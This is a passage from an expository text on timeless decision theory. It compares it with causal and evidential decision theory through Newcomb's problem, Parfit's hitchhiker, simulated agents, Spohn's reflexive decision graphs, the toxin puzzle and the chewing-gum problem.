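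The phrase "this computation" creates two apparent circles. One concerns how a formula can refer to itself at all. If it had to contain a complete copy of its own text, that copy would have to contain another, and so on forever. Yudkowsky describes the formula as a "Godelian diagonal", after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a sentence of arithmetic that refers to itself. Programs that print their own text use the same device. An instruction in English can do it too:

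Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can lead a reader to write out the whole of it without containing a complete copy of itself. If it consists of a recipe followed by a quotation of the recipe, the reader has enough to reconstruct the whole. A decision program can build a full description of itself in the same way, and then look for other places where that program is running.

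The calculation also appears circular, because the agent needs to know the consequences of its decision in order to decide, but seems to need the decision in order to know the consequences. A program that tried to predict its own output by running itself would never finish, because each run would start another. The intervention avoids this because the agent sets its output to each option in turn and works out what follows, instead of calculating the output inside the formula. With seven options, it makes seven calculations and stops. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why decisions involve counterfactual interventions.

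### Counterfactuals in three steps

An agent often knows things that depend on its own decision, and an intervention may conflict with that knowledge. Pearl's method for such cases is to infer the background factors from what we have observed, intervene on the variable, and recompute everything downstream with those factors held fixed.

Suppose a passer-by sees a damp sidewalk on a summer day and wonders whether it would have been damp if the sprinkler had been off. With the figures used earlier, seeing the damp sidewalk raises her probability of rain from 20% to about 46%. She then switches the sprinkler off in her model and recomputes the probability that the sidewalk is damp. Without the sprinkler, it is damp only if it rained, so that probability is also about 46%. Other ways of treating the observation give different answers.

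| What she does with the observation | Probability that the sidewalk would have been damp |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% |
| Uses it to infer the weather, then recomputes the wetness | 46% |
| Holds it fixed after the intervention | 100% |

Switching off a sprinkler doesn't make it rain. But the last treatment keeps the sidewalk damp with the sprinkler off, so she would have to conclude that it had certainly rained. She must instead use the observation as evidence about the background, then let the wetness change.

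TDT applies this method to the agent's logical node. Yudkowsky's example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a selfish traveller dying of thirst in the desert, and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $100 when they arrive. He is very good at reading people, and nothing can force her to pay. Once in the city, an agent following either CDT or EDT would keep the money, treating the rescue as a settled fact. A driver who foresees this will leave her behind. Under TDT, she sets the output of her decision computation to "don't pay" and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the driver's prediction. In that counterfactual he leaves her in the desert, so she pays. The driver can foresee this too, and gives her the ride. She doesn't need to have promised or committed to pay in advance, or even to have known in the desert that he was making a prediction.

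If the driver can make mistakes, the method's answer can depend on how likely the traveller initially thinks she is to pay. Suppose that he reads 90% of people correctly and mistakes the rest for the opposite type, and that she values her life at $1,000,000. If she initially gives herself a 50% chance of paying, then after he gives her a ride, the probability that he read her correctly is 90%. Paying is worth 0.9 × $999,900 = $899,910 and refusing is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, so she pays. But if she initially gives herself only a 5% chance of paying, the ride is evidence that he misread her. The probability that he read her correctly falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. Refusing is now worth about $679,000 and paying only about $321,000, so she refuses.

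With these figures, Pearl's three steps favour paying if her initial probability of paying is above about 10%, and refusing if it is lower. The formula does not determine what that initial probability should be. Yudkowsky's own example avoids this difficulty because his driver is almost never wrong.

### Why the agent intervenes on its output

An agent can misjudge its options if it supposes that it chooses each one in turn and draws whatever conclusions follow. Gary Drescher gave an example in which action A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2, and so on. The agent evaluates A7 and correctly gets 7. It then supposes that it chooses A6. Because it knows that it always chooses an option of the highest value and that A7 is worth 7, it wrongly concludes that A6 must be worth at least 7.

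The inference is sound, but A6 is worth 6. The supposition and the agent's knowledge of itself together contradict what it knows about A6. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could give A6 any value and choose it for that reason.

TDT blocks the inference by having the agent set its output to A6 and delete the arrows into that node. The agent then can't reason back from the output to the calculation that would have produced it. It considers only the consequences of A6, which are worth 6. If A7 is the last action on the list, the agent chooses A7.

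The same inference is valid outside the formula. If an agent forgot its decision and then learned from a reliable witness that it had picked A6, it should conclude that it had rated A6 above A7. Yudkowsky compares this to the assassination of President Kennedy. If we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude from that evidence that someone else did. But if an intervention had stopped Oswald from shooting him, then on the usual account nobody else would have.

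Wei Dai doubted that any of this required causal graphs. His *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a program that turns memories and observations into an output. The agent would run a model of the world in which the instruction "return A6" replaced it, and find that the result was worth 6. Dai saw no harm in letting the agent assume, while it made its predictions, that A6 was the best option. The assumption might even help it predict a similar agent about to face the same choice. The agent would drop the assumption before calculating any utilities.

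Yudkowsky granted that an agent able to run the entire rest of the universe as a program might not need causal graphs. But a real agent is part of the universe it is trying to model. The transistors in its computer exert a slight gravitational pull on their surroundings, and the transistors' states depend on calculations the agent has not finished. The agent needs exact rules for what it may infer from supposing that it gives a particular output, and Pearl's graphs provide those rules.

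Dai's answer shows that Drescher's example can be handled without causal graphs, since other ways of isolating the supposition also give A6 its correct value of 6. Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake. He had meant only to show that a theory of choice must specify what to hold fixed when the agent considers an option.

Drescher also restated TDT to start from a physical agent's act. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent views itself as a computation that may run in several places. Drescher was reluctant to identify himself with a computation that he and Yudkowsky might share in a game, because each would want a different player to score points. He preferred to say that if he were to choose one way, then "if-timelessly" the other player would too. He thought the two versions were equivalent, but people can use his without first accepting that they are computations.

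### Worlds not yet known to be impossible

A computation has exactly one output, so when a timeless agent considers any other output, it imagines something as impossible as 678 × 987 being 669168. A claim about what would be so if a fixed computation had a different output is a logical counterfactual, and TDT requires the agent to compare several of them. Yudkowsky objects to CDT that when the Predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent exactly, a causal agent imagines one computation giving different outputs in the simulation and in her own head. This objection looks unfair, because the causal agent can reply that TDT also requires agents to imagine contradictions.

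Yudkowsky accepts that the timeless agent also imagines a contradiction, but he argues that, unlike the causal agent, it can't see the contradiction while imagining it. He compares the timeless agent to mathematicians who, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, reasoned about what would follow if it were false. An agent that is still deliberating does not know which of its possible outputs is the real one. Even a confident guess isn't knowledge if the agent admits a tiny chance that further thought would change its mind.

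The distinction is real and matches the treatment of the two calculators, but it gives TDT less protection than Yudkowsky needs. In Drescher's example, the agent knows what A6 and A7 are worth and that it always picks the best option, so it could immediately infer that it will not choose A6. Its counterfactuals depend on the deleted arrows, which block the bad inference whether or not the agent has noticed that A6 is impossible. If they depended on ignorance instead, the agent would have to avoid noticing this. A defender of CDT can then ask why an intervention may override the agent's knowledge of its own output but not its knowledge that two runs of one computation agree.

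She can also deny that she is imagining a contradiction, using a reply that Yudkowsky himself provides. She imagines that an outside force, unknown to the Predictor, presses the button for one box. The computation still has the same output everywhere, and only the button press differs from it. This world is strange but consistent. The disagreement is then about which imagined change shows an agent what its choice would achieve, which consistency alone cannot settle.

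In a separate argument, Yudkowsky invites each agent to try the other option once, out of curiosity. A timeless agent who took both boxes would find $1,000, as she had calculated. A causal agent who took only box B would find a million dollars in it, although he had expected it to be empty whichever option he chose. If he knew he was about to try the experiment, the causal agent could revise his forecast beforehand and expect a full box. Yudkowsky objects that nobody lets physicists change their predictions like this when they hear that someone plans an unusual experiment. But the causal agent's plan is evidence about what the Predictor has done, and he is entitled to use it.

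The experiment shows that the timeless agent's calculations match what happens to people who actually choose each option. It doesn't refute the causal agent's claim about what would happen if something overrode his choice. Yudkowsky admits that no observation could decide between the theories, because each can correctly predict the result of the act it recommends, and their predictions differ for acts that the agent doesn't perform.

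### Determining a fixed outcome

Even if a decision computation can have only one output, Yudkowsky holds that the agent chooses it in the sense of determining the outcome without changing it. Something changes when it is in one state and then in another, like an egg that is whole at 7 a.m. and broken at 8 a.m. The future as a whole happens once, as the past did, so it has no earlier and later versions. When people say they have changed the future, their prediction of it has changed.

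A fixed future may still depend on what people decide. For contrast, Yudkowsky imagines a world where it doesn't. An alien writes a novel and has living people act it out, while hidden machinery corrects any departure from the plot. If Hitler refuses to play his part, the machinery alters his mind or puts the necessary ideas into someone else's, and the Second World War still takes place on schedule. The characters' decisions make no difference to the outcome. Our world has no such machinery, as far as Yudkowsky knows, and what happens in it depends partly on the calculations people carry out when they decide.

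This removes one objection to TDT, that it makes no sense to choose the output of a fixed computation. It doesn't settle which distant or past events depend on that output.

### The missing algorithm

Yudkowsky describes the timeless procedure in words in section 12 of the 2010 paper and postpones the formal algorithm. He says he wants to add some significant steps related to ratifiability, which he can justify best by working through an example. Neither the algorithm nor the extra steps appear in the paper. The rest of the section applies the procedure informally to Newcomb's problem, and the final section argues that agents determine the future without changing it. A reader had failed to find a "formal presentation" in the first copy, and the cleaned-up manuscript also lacks one.

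The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called an act ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who knows she has chosen it. In Newcomb's problem, someone who knows she has chosen only box B expects it to contain a million dollars. She would then do better by taking both boxes, so her choice is not ratifiable. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, because someone who has chosen to do so expects box B to be empty and sees no reason to leave $1,000 behind. TDT recommends taking only box B, so it could not have adopted Jeffrey's test unchanged. Yudkowsky may have had in mind some rule about how an agent should use beliefs about its own decision. The hitchhiker with the fallible driver needs such a rule, because her choice depends on how likely she already thought she was to pay.

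A larger gap is in the procedure's first step, drawing the graph. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky expected an algorithm for the whole theory to be hard to produce, because programs could discover only small causal networks from data and logical nodes made the task harder. He proposed that people draw the graph. When Dai asked what the graphs would add to his own theory, Yudkowsky distinguished inventing a graph, which was "still magic", from updating it for a given output, which Pearl had shown how to do. TDT's formula covers only the updating, so two people who agree on the formula can still reach opposite decisions if they disagree about which events depend on the agent's computation.

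## Newcomb's problem on the extended graph

In both causal decision theory (CDT) and timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should choose by intervening on a causal graph. The theories differ in which node the agent should set. In Newcomb's problem, this difference alone leads a CDT agent to take both boxes and a TDT agent to take only box B.

### The graph under causal decision theory

Yudkowsky gives the story a timetable. At 7 a.m. the Predictor observes the player's state of mind, at 7:30 it fills box B or leaves it empty, and at 8 the player chooses. With a node added for the player's winnings, the causal decision theorist's graph is:

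- state of mind at 7 a.m. ← f₁(u₁)
- prediction ← f₂(state of mind)
- box B ← f₃(prediction)
- act at 8 a.m. ← f₄(state of mind)
- winnings ← f₅(box B, act)

The state of mind is a common cause of the prediction and the act, so this graph can account for the Predictor's perfect record. Someone who sees a player take only box B can reason back from the act to the state of mind, then forward to the prediction, and conclude that the box holds a million dollars.

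The player, however, intervenes on the act. He replaces the fourth line with "act ← only box B" or "act ← both boxes", which removes the arrow from his state of mind. His choice then carries no information about the prediction. If *s* stands for a possible state of mind, the probability that box B is full is

P(full | do(act)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(full | s)

The act does not appear on the right-hand side, so the probability that the box is full is the same for both acts. Suppose half of the past players took one box, half took both, and the Predictor was always right. A player who doesn't know which kind of person he is might think the box is 50% likely to be full. A player who knows that he is a causal decision theorist, and that the Predictor knows it too, gives this a probability of zero. Both players take both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability.

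Yudkowsky objects that such a player treats himself as a special case. He imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. Bob correctly predicts that box B will contain a million dollars when someone else takes only that box, but on his own turn he switches to a graph without the arrow that those predictions relied on.

Bob has a reasonable answer to the charge of special treatment. He distinguishes forecasting an act from evaluating it, whoever is acting. He would delete the same arrow when advising a friend and keep it when betting on his own behaviour. A timeless agent also deletes arrows when she evaluates her options. The charge therefore doesn't show that Bob has deleted the wrong one.

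### Andy and his simulation

The story so far doesn't explain how anyone could predict choices so well. Yudkowsky supplies a mechanism by imagining Andy, an agent whose mind and surroundings can run again exactly as before. He might be a human being whose brain someone has transferred to a computer. The experiment has four steps:

1. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings.
2. They run the copy and play it a recording, which announces that they have already filled box B or left it empty and asks for a choice.
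3. They put a million dollars in box B if the simulated Andy presses the button for only box B, and nothing if he presses the button for both.
4. At 8 a.m. they play the same recording to the real Andy, who presses a button and later finds the money in his bank account.

The simulated Andy and the real one press the same button unless the hardware fails. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue against philosophers who call Newcomb's problem logically impossible. An experiment like this requires a mind that can be copied, but no signal from the future.

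Someone who had examined Andy completely at 7 a.m., without working out what he would decide, would be in the same position as the observer with the two calculators. She would not know which button he was going to press, but she would be sure that the simulated Andy and the real Andy would press the same one. His state at 7 a.m. therefore does not screen off one choice from the other, although on the causal decision theorist's graph it should. The extended graph adds a logical node, D, for the output of Andy's decision computation:

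- Andy at 7 a.m. ← f₁(u₁)
- D ← f₂(u₂)
- simulated choice ← f₃(D, Andy at 7 a.m.)
- box B ← f₄(simulated choice)
- actual choice ← f₅(D, Andy at 7 a.m.)
- winnings ← f₆(box B, actual choice)

Andy and an outside observer can use the same graph to make predictions. Anyone who thinks there is a 60% chance that Andy will take only box B should also think there is a 60% chance that the box contains a million dollars. This includes Andy while he is still deciding.

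To choose under TDT, Andy sets D to each output in turn and recomputes the nodes below it.

| Output of D | Simulated choice | Box B | Actual choice | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only box B | Only box B | $1,000,000 | Only box B | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Andy takes only box B. The original payoff table had two further entries, $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when B is full and $0 for taking only B when it is empty. He would receive either amount only if he and his simulation chose differently. The dominance argument compares the two entries in each column, and on this graph one entry in each column has probability zero.

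A causal decision theorist can accept the whole graph as a description of Andy's situation and still take both boxes. She intervenes on the actual choice, which deletes the arrows into it from D and from Andy's earlier state but leaves the arrows that lead to box B. If she gives a 60% probability to D being "only box B", then taking one box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $601,000. TDT recommends one box because it intervenes on D instead of the actual choice.

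Exact simulation is nevertheless a poor test of the two theories. The recording is true when the real Andy hears it and false when the simulated Andy does, and neither can tell which he is. Suppose Andy is a causal agent who gives each possibility a probability of 50% and wants the real Andy to be rich. If he is the simulation, pressing the button for only box B causes the experimenters to put in a million dollars. If he is the real Andy, pressing it costs him $1,000. On average he gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so he takes only box B for purely causal reasons. The theories more clearly recommend different choices when the Predictor predicts Andy's choice without creating a second Andy.

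### Predicting without an exact copy

A predictor may be able to find the output of a long calculation by doing a short one. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5,050, the same number he would have reached by adding them one by one.

Suppose the Predictor has a simplified model of Andy that leaves out some of his thinking, and a proof that the omitted parts never affect his answer. Andy's computation then outputs "only box B" if and only if the model does. Statements that imply each other must have the same probability, so both computations can share one logical node. The graph and the decision don't change. Andy doesn't have to believe that anyone simulated him in full, as long as he knows that the simplified model gives the same answer.

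In a weaker case, the Predictor simulates Andy in surroundings that differ slightly from the real ones. The real Andy will sit in a room with green walls. The Predictor runs a million simulations in rooms of every colour except green, and Andy takes only box B in 99.9% of them. It concludes with 99.9% confidence that he will do the same in the green room. Each colour gives Andy a different input, so the computations differ, but we would still expect their results to agree because wall colour has no bearing on the reasons for taking one box or two.

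This holds only if Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room. If he knew, he could plan to take both boxes when he saw green walls and one box otherwise, and the simulations would mislead the Predictor. Andy might also be so unstable that tiny differences in his surroundings changed his answer, with 70% of the simulations going one way and 30% the other. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely for anyone who chooses for good reasons. He adds that a philosopher who bothered to argue that small disturbances make prediction impossible would probably hold such strong views on Newcomb's problem that he would be easy to predict.

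Yudkowsky would be sceptical, but open to persuasion, if he heard of a human who could talk to someone for an hour and then predict their choice with 90% accuracy. Such a person would make the prediction without proving anything about the player's reasoning or simulating it neuron by neuron. The prediction may therefore differ from the player's choice, so the two can no longer share a node.

### The arrow to a fallible prediction

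For a predictor that is reliable but can make mistakes, Yudkowsky keeps the logical node D for the agent's computation and gives the prediction an ordinary node of its own. An arrow runs from D to the prediction:

prediction ← f(D, u)

where u covers whatever may cause the Predictor to make a mistake. The direction of this arrow is crucial. TDT deletes the arrows into D before comparing the options. If the arrow ran from the prediction to D, it would disappear, and the agent would take both boxes just as under CDT.

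Yudkowsky gives several reasons for his arrangement. Without a connection, D and the prediction would be independent, and nobody could infer what was in the box from Andy's choice. The prediction would need its own logical node only if the Predictor's computation also ran in more than one place that mattered. The Predictor's model reflects Andy's reasoning, and an investigator could check the model for errors by examining the world. Finally, the Predictor would alter its simulation to match any change in Andy's computation, but altering the simulation would not change Andy's behaviour.

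Only the last reason gives the kind of evidence about the arrow's direction that an experiment on a sidewalk would. It makes the arrow plausible without directly testing it, because altering Andy's program gives him a different computation to run. A timeless agent who sets D instead supposes that the same computation has a different output. Yudkowsky calls his own reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool for uncertainty about related mathematical facts. He would abandon the rule if it led an agent to imagine a world she knew to be inconsistent, or to give a high probability to one she knew to be improbable.

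He does defend the use of probabilities here, by pointing out that mathematicians already accept a fallible test for whether a number is prime. Each round of the Rabin–Miller test uses a randomly chosen base, and a number that is not prime passes at most a quarter of the time. Its chance of passing ten independent rounds is therefore at most 1/4¹⁰, or less than one in a million. The test result is good evidence about whether the number is prime, even though its being prime is not a matter of chance.

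### How accurate the Predictor must be

The arrow lets us calculate when a timeless agent should stop taking one box. Suppose that, whichever output D has, the Predictor predicts it correctly with probability *r*, and that utility equals dollars. The two options are worth:

- only box B: $1,000,000 × r
- both boxes: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − r)

Taking only box B is better when 1,000,000r > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, which means that r must be greater than 0.5005.

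| Accuracy *r* | Only box B | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.999 | $999,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The threshold is so close to 50% because the prize in box B is a thousand times as large as the one in box A. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the same threshold, as calculated earlier, because on this graph the agent's output and the contents of box B are related only through the arrow to the prediction. Supposing that the agent gives a certain output therefore leads to the same probabilities as learning that it does.

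A timeless agent also responds smoothly to changes in the evidence. When *r* falls from 1 to 0.999, the value of each option changes only slightly, and the recommended choice stays the same. Yudkowsky considers this desirable because the difference between probabilities of 0 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ should rarely affect what anyone does.

He also considers an Andy who isn't sure how the Predictor works. Suppose there is a probability *g* that the Predictor uses a computation whose output always matches Andy's, and that it otherwise tosses a fair coin. Taking only box B raises the probability that box B is full by *g*. The expected gain is $1,000,000 × *g*, which exceeds the $1,000 given up whenever *g* is greater than 0.001. At that value, the Predictor's overall accuracy is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, the same threshold as before. A timeless agent who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the Predictor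 models her should therefore take only box B.

A good record alone is not enough, however. A machine might fill box B in every game without examining anyone. If 990 of its first 1,000 players took only box B, the machine would appear to have predicted correctly 99% of the time. But the next player would find a million dollars in box B whatever she did, so a timeless agent who knew how the machine worked would take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. Because of such cases, Yudkowsky requires the Predictor to have been right both about people who take only box B and about people who take both boxes.

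This requirement excludes the machine but not every misleading record. A predictor might only check whether a player is a professional decision theorist, in a town where all the decision theorists have taken both boxes and everyone else has taken one. It would have a perfect record with both kinds of player. But it would ignore how a particular player reasoned, so no arrow would run from her computation to the prediction, and a timeless agent would take both boxes. In general, if *a* is the probability of a full box when D is set to "only box B" and *b* is the probability when D is set to "both boxes", taking one box is better only if *a* − *b* is greater than 0.001. To estimate that difference, a player needs to know something about how the Predictor works as well as how often it has been right.

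### A bet that the causal agent loses

Causal decision theorists often explain their poor results by saying that the game rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky gives an example in which a causal agent ends up with less money than even someone else who takes both boxes. The Predictor has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games, so the agent, who regards his own choice as unconnected with the prediction, gives the box a 63% probability of being full. He can press only one of three buttons. The first takes only box B, the second takes both boxes, and the third takes both boxes and stakes $100 on a bet that pays 5-for-1 if box B is full.

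A bet at 5-for-1 returns $500 on a $100 stake, so by his reckoning it is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215.

| Button | Value the agent calculates | Money received by someone the Predictor reads correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $630,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $631,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes and the bet | $631,215 | $900 |

The agent presses the last button. The Predictor has foreseen that he will take both boxes, so box B is empty and he loses his $100 stake. He can't blame this loss on the Predictor rewarding irrationality, because the Predictor would also have left box B empty for someone who took both boxes but declined the bet, and that person would have kept the $100.

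The 63% figure is a mistake here because it applies to a player picked at random, and the agent knows more about himself than that. Yudkowsky concludes that a causal agent must know his decision before he makes it, since he can't decline the bet once he has pressed the button.

A causal decision theorist can meet this demand with Jeffrey's test of ratifiability. Once the agent notices that he is about to take both boxes with the bet, he should conclude that box B is probably empty. The bet then looks bad, so he switches to the button for both boxes without the bet, which passes the test. The example therefore refutes a version of CDT in which the agent relies on the overall record and ignores what he knows about himself, but it doesn't refute a more careful version.

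The defender can also propose testing his predictions with the outside force described earlier, which presses the button without the Predictor's knowledge. If it pressed "only box B" for him, he would get nothing, as he calculated. If it pressed "both boxes" for a timeless agent, she would get $1,001,000, more than she gets by her own method.

Both claims are correct, and they show that CDT accurately describes the effects of such a force. The 63% is also correct in a limited sense, since if the force pressed the last button for 100 players picked at random, about 63 of them would win the bet. But the agent with three buttons wants to know what he will get by pressing one himself, after reasoning that the Predictor may have foreseen. The defender needs a further argument that the agent should rank his options by what would happen if something bypassed that reasoning.

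### Three places to intervene

An agent who agrees that decisions have causes can still choose where on the graph to intervene. It can set its act, the output of its computation, or its inner makeup, which is the physical circuitry that turns what the agent perceives into what it does.

Setting the act gives CDT. Box B does not depend on the act, so the agent takes both boxes.

An agent that sets its inner makeup asks what would follow if its circuitry were the kind that takes one box. The Predictor examined that circuitry before making its prediction, so it would have found a one-boxer and put the million in box B. The agent therefore takes only box B. It relies only on ordinary physical arrows, so it needs no logical node.

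A TDT agent sets the output of its computation, and it also takes only box B. We can't tell its rule from the inner-makeup rule in the usual versions of Newcomb's problem, because the Predictor learns about the computation by examining the circuitry that runs it. To tell the rules apart, we need a case with two identical agents that have no common physical cause.

Suppose that engineers on two distant planets have independently written the same short decision program and run it on the same input. The Predictor watches only the agent on the second planet, and fills the first agent's box B if the second takes only one box. The first agent knows all this. If it imagines different circuitry for itself, nothing changes on the other planet, since no arrow in the graph runs from its own circuitry to its twin's. The probability that box B is full is then the same for both options, so the agent takes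 both boxes. If it instead sets the output of the computation that both machines run, the choice on the other planet changes too. Taking only box B is then worth $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000.

| Node the agent sets | The Predictor examines the agent | The Predictor watches an independent twin |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Inner makeup | Only box B | Both boxes |
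| Output of the computation | Only box B | Only box B |

Such a coincidence would be astonishing between two human minds, but two engineers could easily write the same ten-line program. Similarly, two calculators from unrelated manufacturers display the same result because they perform the same multiplication. Anyone who accepts the logical node for predicting the calculators should accept it for predicting the twins. Whether an agent should also set that node when it chooses is a separate question, and this is the case where the answer matters.

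### Spohn's causal argument for one box

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argues without using logical nodes that causal decision theorists should take only box B on their own principles. He had been committed to taking both boxes since 1976, but came to think that two-boxers' usual excuse for ending up poorer was self-pitying and wrong.

Spohn's argument depends on separating a decision from the act that carries it out. In Newcomb's problem, the act is taking a box or boxes, and the decision is an earlier mental state, a combination of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. Spohn complains that most decision theorists use one node for both. An ordinary decision graph contains acts and events, and his "reflexive decision graph" adds the decisions that cause the acts. His reflexive graph for Newcomb's problem has arrows from the decision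 to the prediction and the act, and arrows from those two to the winnings.

On this graph, the decision is a common cause of the prediction and the act. If deciding to take only box B leads the Predictor to expect it, then that decision has the better effects, and a causal agent should make it. The agent then carries it out when he faces the boxes. If we remove the decision node from the graph, a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction remains. Spohn explains this arrow as a remnant of the common cause, although it looks like causation running backwards in time.

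Eells had drawn a similar graph in 1982 and reached the opposite conclusion. In his version, some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, and the decision influences only the act. Once the agent knows his decision, knowing the factor would not help him predict his act, and the correlation between his act and the prediction disappears. The agent therefore takes both boxes. The two philosophers disagree about whether the arrow to the prediction starts at the decision or at a cause of the decision.

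Spohn thinks his case is clearest in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks it. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and because she can foresee this, she seems unable to honestly form the intention. On Spohn's graph, a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The decision is worth making because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so she drinks the toxin at noon.

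Spohn gives weight to a correlation between an act and something else only when the decision causes both. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, since abstaining would not remove the gene. Now suppose instead that the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn's argument requires decisions to have effects other than the acts they lead to, which he finds plausible because people's faces and gestures often reveal what they intend.

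Spohn admits one weakness. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but the player in Newcomb's problem may first hear about the game when she is standing in front of the boxes, after the Predictor has gone. For her decision to have influenced the prediction, she must have been committed to taking one box all along, without having thought about it. He replies that people hold many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and that deliberation often reveals a decision already made. This may be true of someone with settled views about such games, but it is harder to believe of a player who is torn between the two arguments and changes her mind several times before choosing.

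Andy's case shows what a logical node adds. Suppose he is undecided at 7 a.m. and works out his answer only after hearing the recording. His decision at 8 a.m. comes too late to influence the simulation, so Spohn's graph needs an earlier commitment that Andy doesn't seem to have. TDT needs no such commitment, because D stands for the output of the reasoning that first the simulated Andy and then the real Andy carry out. With the independent twins, even an early commitment would not help, because nothing the first agent ever decides physically influences the second. A causal agent who follows Spohn would therefore take both boxes.

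## The chewing-gum problem

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend taking only box B in Newcomb's problem, so logical nodes might be just a roundabout way of following correlations. The chewing-gum problem tests this, because following the correlation there seems to lead to a harmful choice. To avoid that choice, TDT has to agree with causal decision theory (CDT).

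### A gene behind the correlation

Yudkowsky presents the case through two medical studies. In the first, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. In the second, researchers find that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, so they record deaths separately for people with and without it.

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
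| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum protects people with and without the gene, and in a test tube the saliva from chewing kills the bacteria that form abscesses. Chewers die more often only because the gene makes people prone to both abscesses and chewing.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the gene. If she chews, her risk of death is 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%. If she doesn't, it is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%. For any probability *q* of having the gene, chewing lowers her risk by 3 + 7*q* percentage points, so she should chew. This is the CDT calculation, which uses the same probability of the gene for both acts.

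Nozick's 1969 paper already contained cases like this. Yudkowsky calls them Solomon's Problem, after a version by Gibbard and Harper. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife, and knows that kings who do such things often face revolts. But the revolts result from these kings' sneaky bearing, not from the act itself. In the better-known smoking lesion, which *Realistic Newcomb Problems* uses to introduce "medical Newcomb problems", smoking is correlated with lung cancer but doesn't cause it. Yudkowsky prefers gum because smoking really does cause cancer, and people find it hard to reason from a premise they know is false.

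Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they follow the dominance argument in these cases but not in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper thought the two kinds of problem had the same structure. Yudkowsky first notes that a causal agent would gladly bind herself to taking one box before the Predictor examines her, whereas she never has a reason to bind herself to avoiding gum.

### The evidential calculation

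Under EDT, an agent has to ask how likely she is to have the gene given that she chews. The mortality table doesn't contain this information, so suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of other people have the gene. Her risk of death is then:

- if she chews: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- if she doesn't: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

She avoids gum, and she would still narrowly prefer to avoid it if the correlation were much weaker, with the gene present in 54% of chewers and 46% of other people. A friend who heard that she had started chewing would have good reason to worry about her, even though chewing would have lowered her risk.

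Yudkowsky also applies his test of trying the other option here. Suppose abscesses are only uncomfortable, and each day carries a new chance of getting one. An evidential agent without the gene, who has always avoided gum, chews it for a few months. He expects many more abscesses but gets fewer. He can reply that he chewed out of curiosity, unlike the chewers in the study, so his chewing was no sign of the gene. This explains why his forecast was wrong, but it also undermines his reason for avoiding gum. Anyone who has read the second study also has a reason to chew that the people in it may have lacked.

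The case against EDT therefore needs the correlation to persist among people who know about the research. Yudkowsky notes that the correlation would disappear in a population of causal decision theorists. Everyone who read the study would chew gum, with or without the gene, so their chewing would no longer be evidence of having it.

### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT argue that their agent would chew gum. In the tickle defence, which Yudkowsky credits to Eells, the gene influences a person's choice by giving her an urge to chew. She can infer from the urge, or its absence, whether she has the gene. This screens off her choice from the gene, meaning that chewing gives her no further evidence about whether she has it. If she notices the urge, she compares an 89% chance of death if she chews with 99% if she doesn't, and chews. If she notices no urge, she compares 8% with 11% and also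 chews.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that makes people both like grapes and spontaneously combust. Someone who finds that he wants grapes may as well eat them.

People often misread their own motives, however, so Eells developed a "meta-tickle" defence. The agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about the gene, and reconsiders, repeating this until her decision is stable. Yudkowsky objects that she has to keep revising the probabilities of her own choices, and that the process may never end. His main complaint is that, by Eells's own account, this procedure leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. At the time this counted in the theory's favour, because most decision theorists thought taking both boxes was rational.

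The process favours two-boxing for the same reason that Jeffrey's test of ratifiability does. If a player already knows from her inclination everything she could learn about the prediction from her choice, only a decision to take both boxes is stable.

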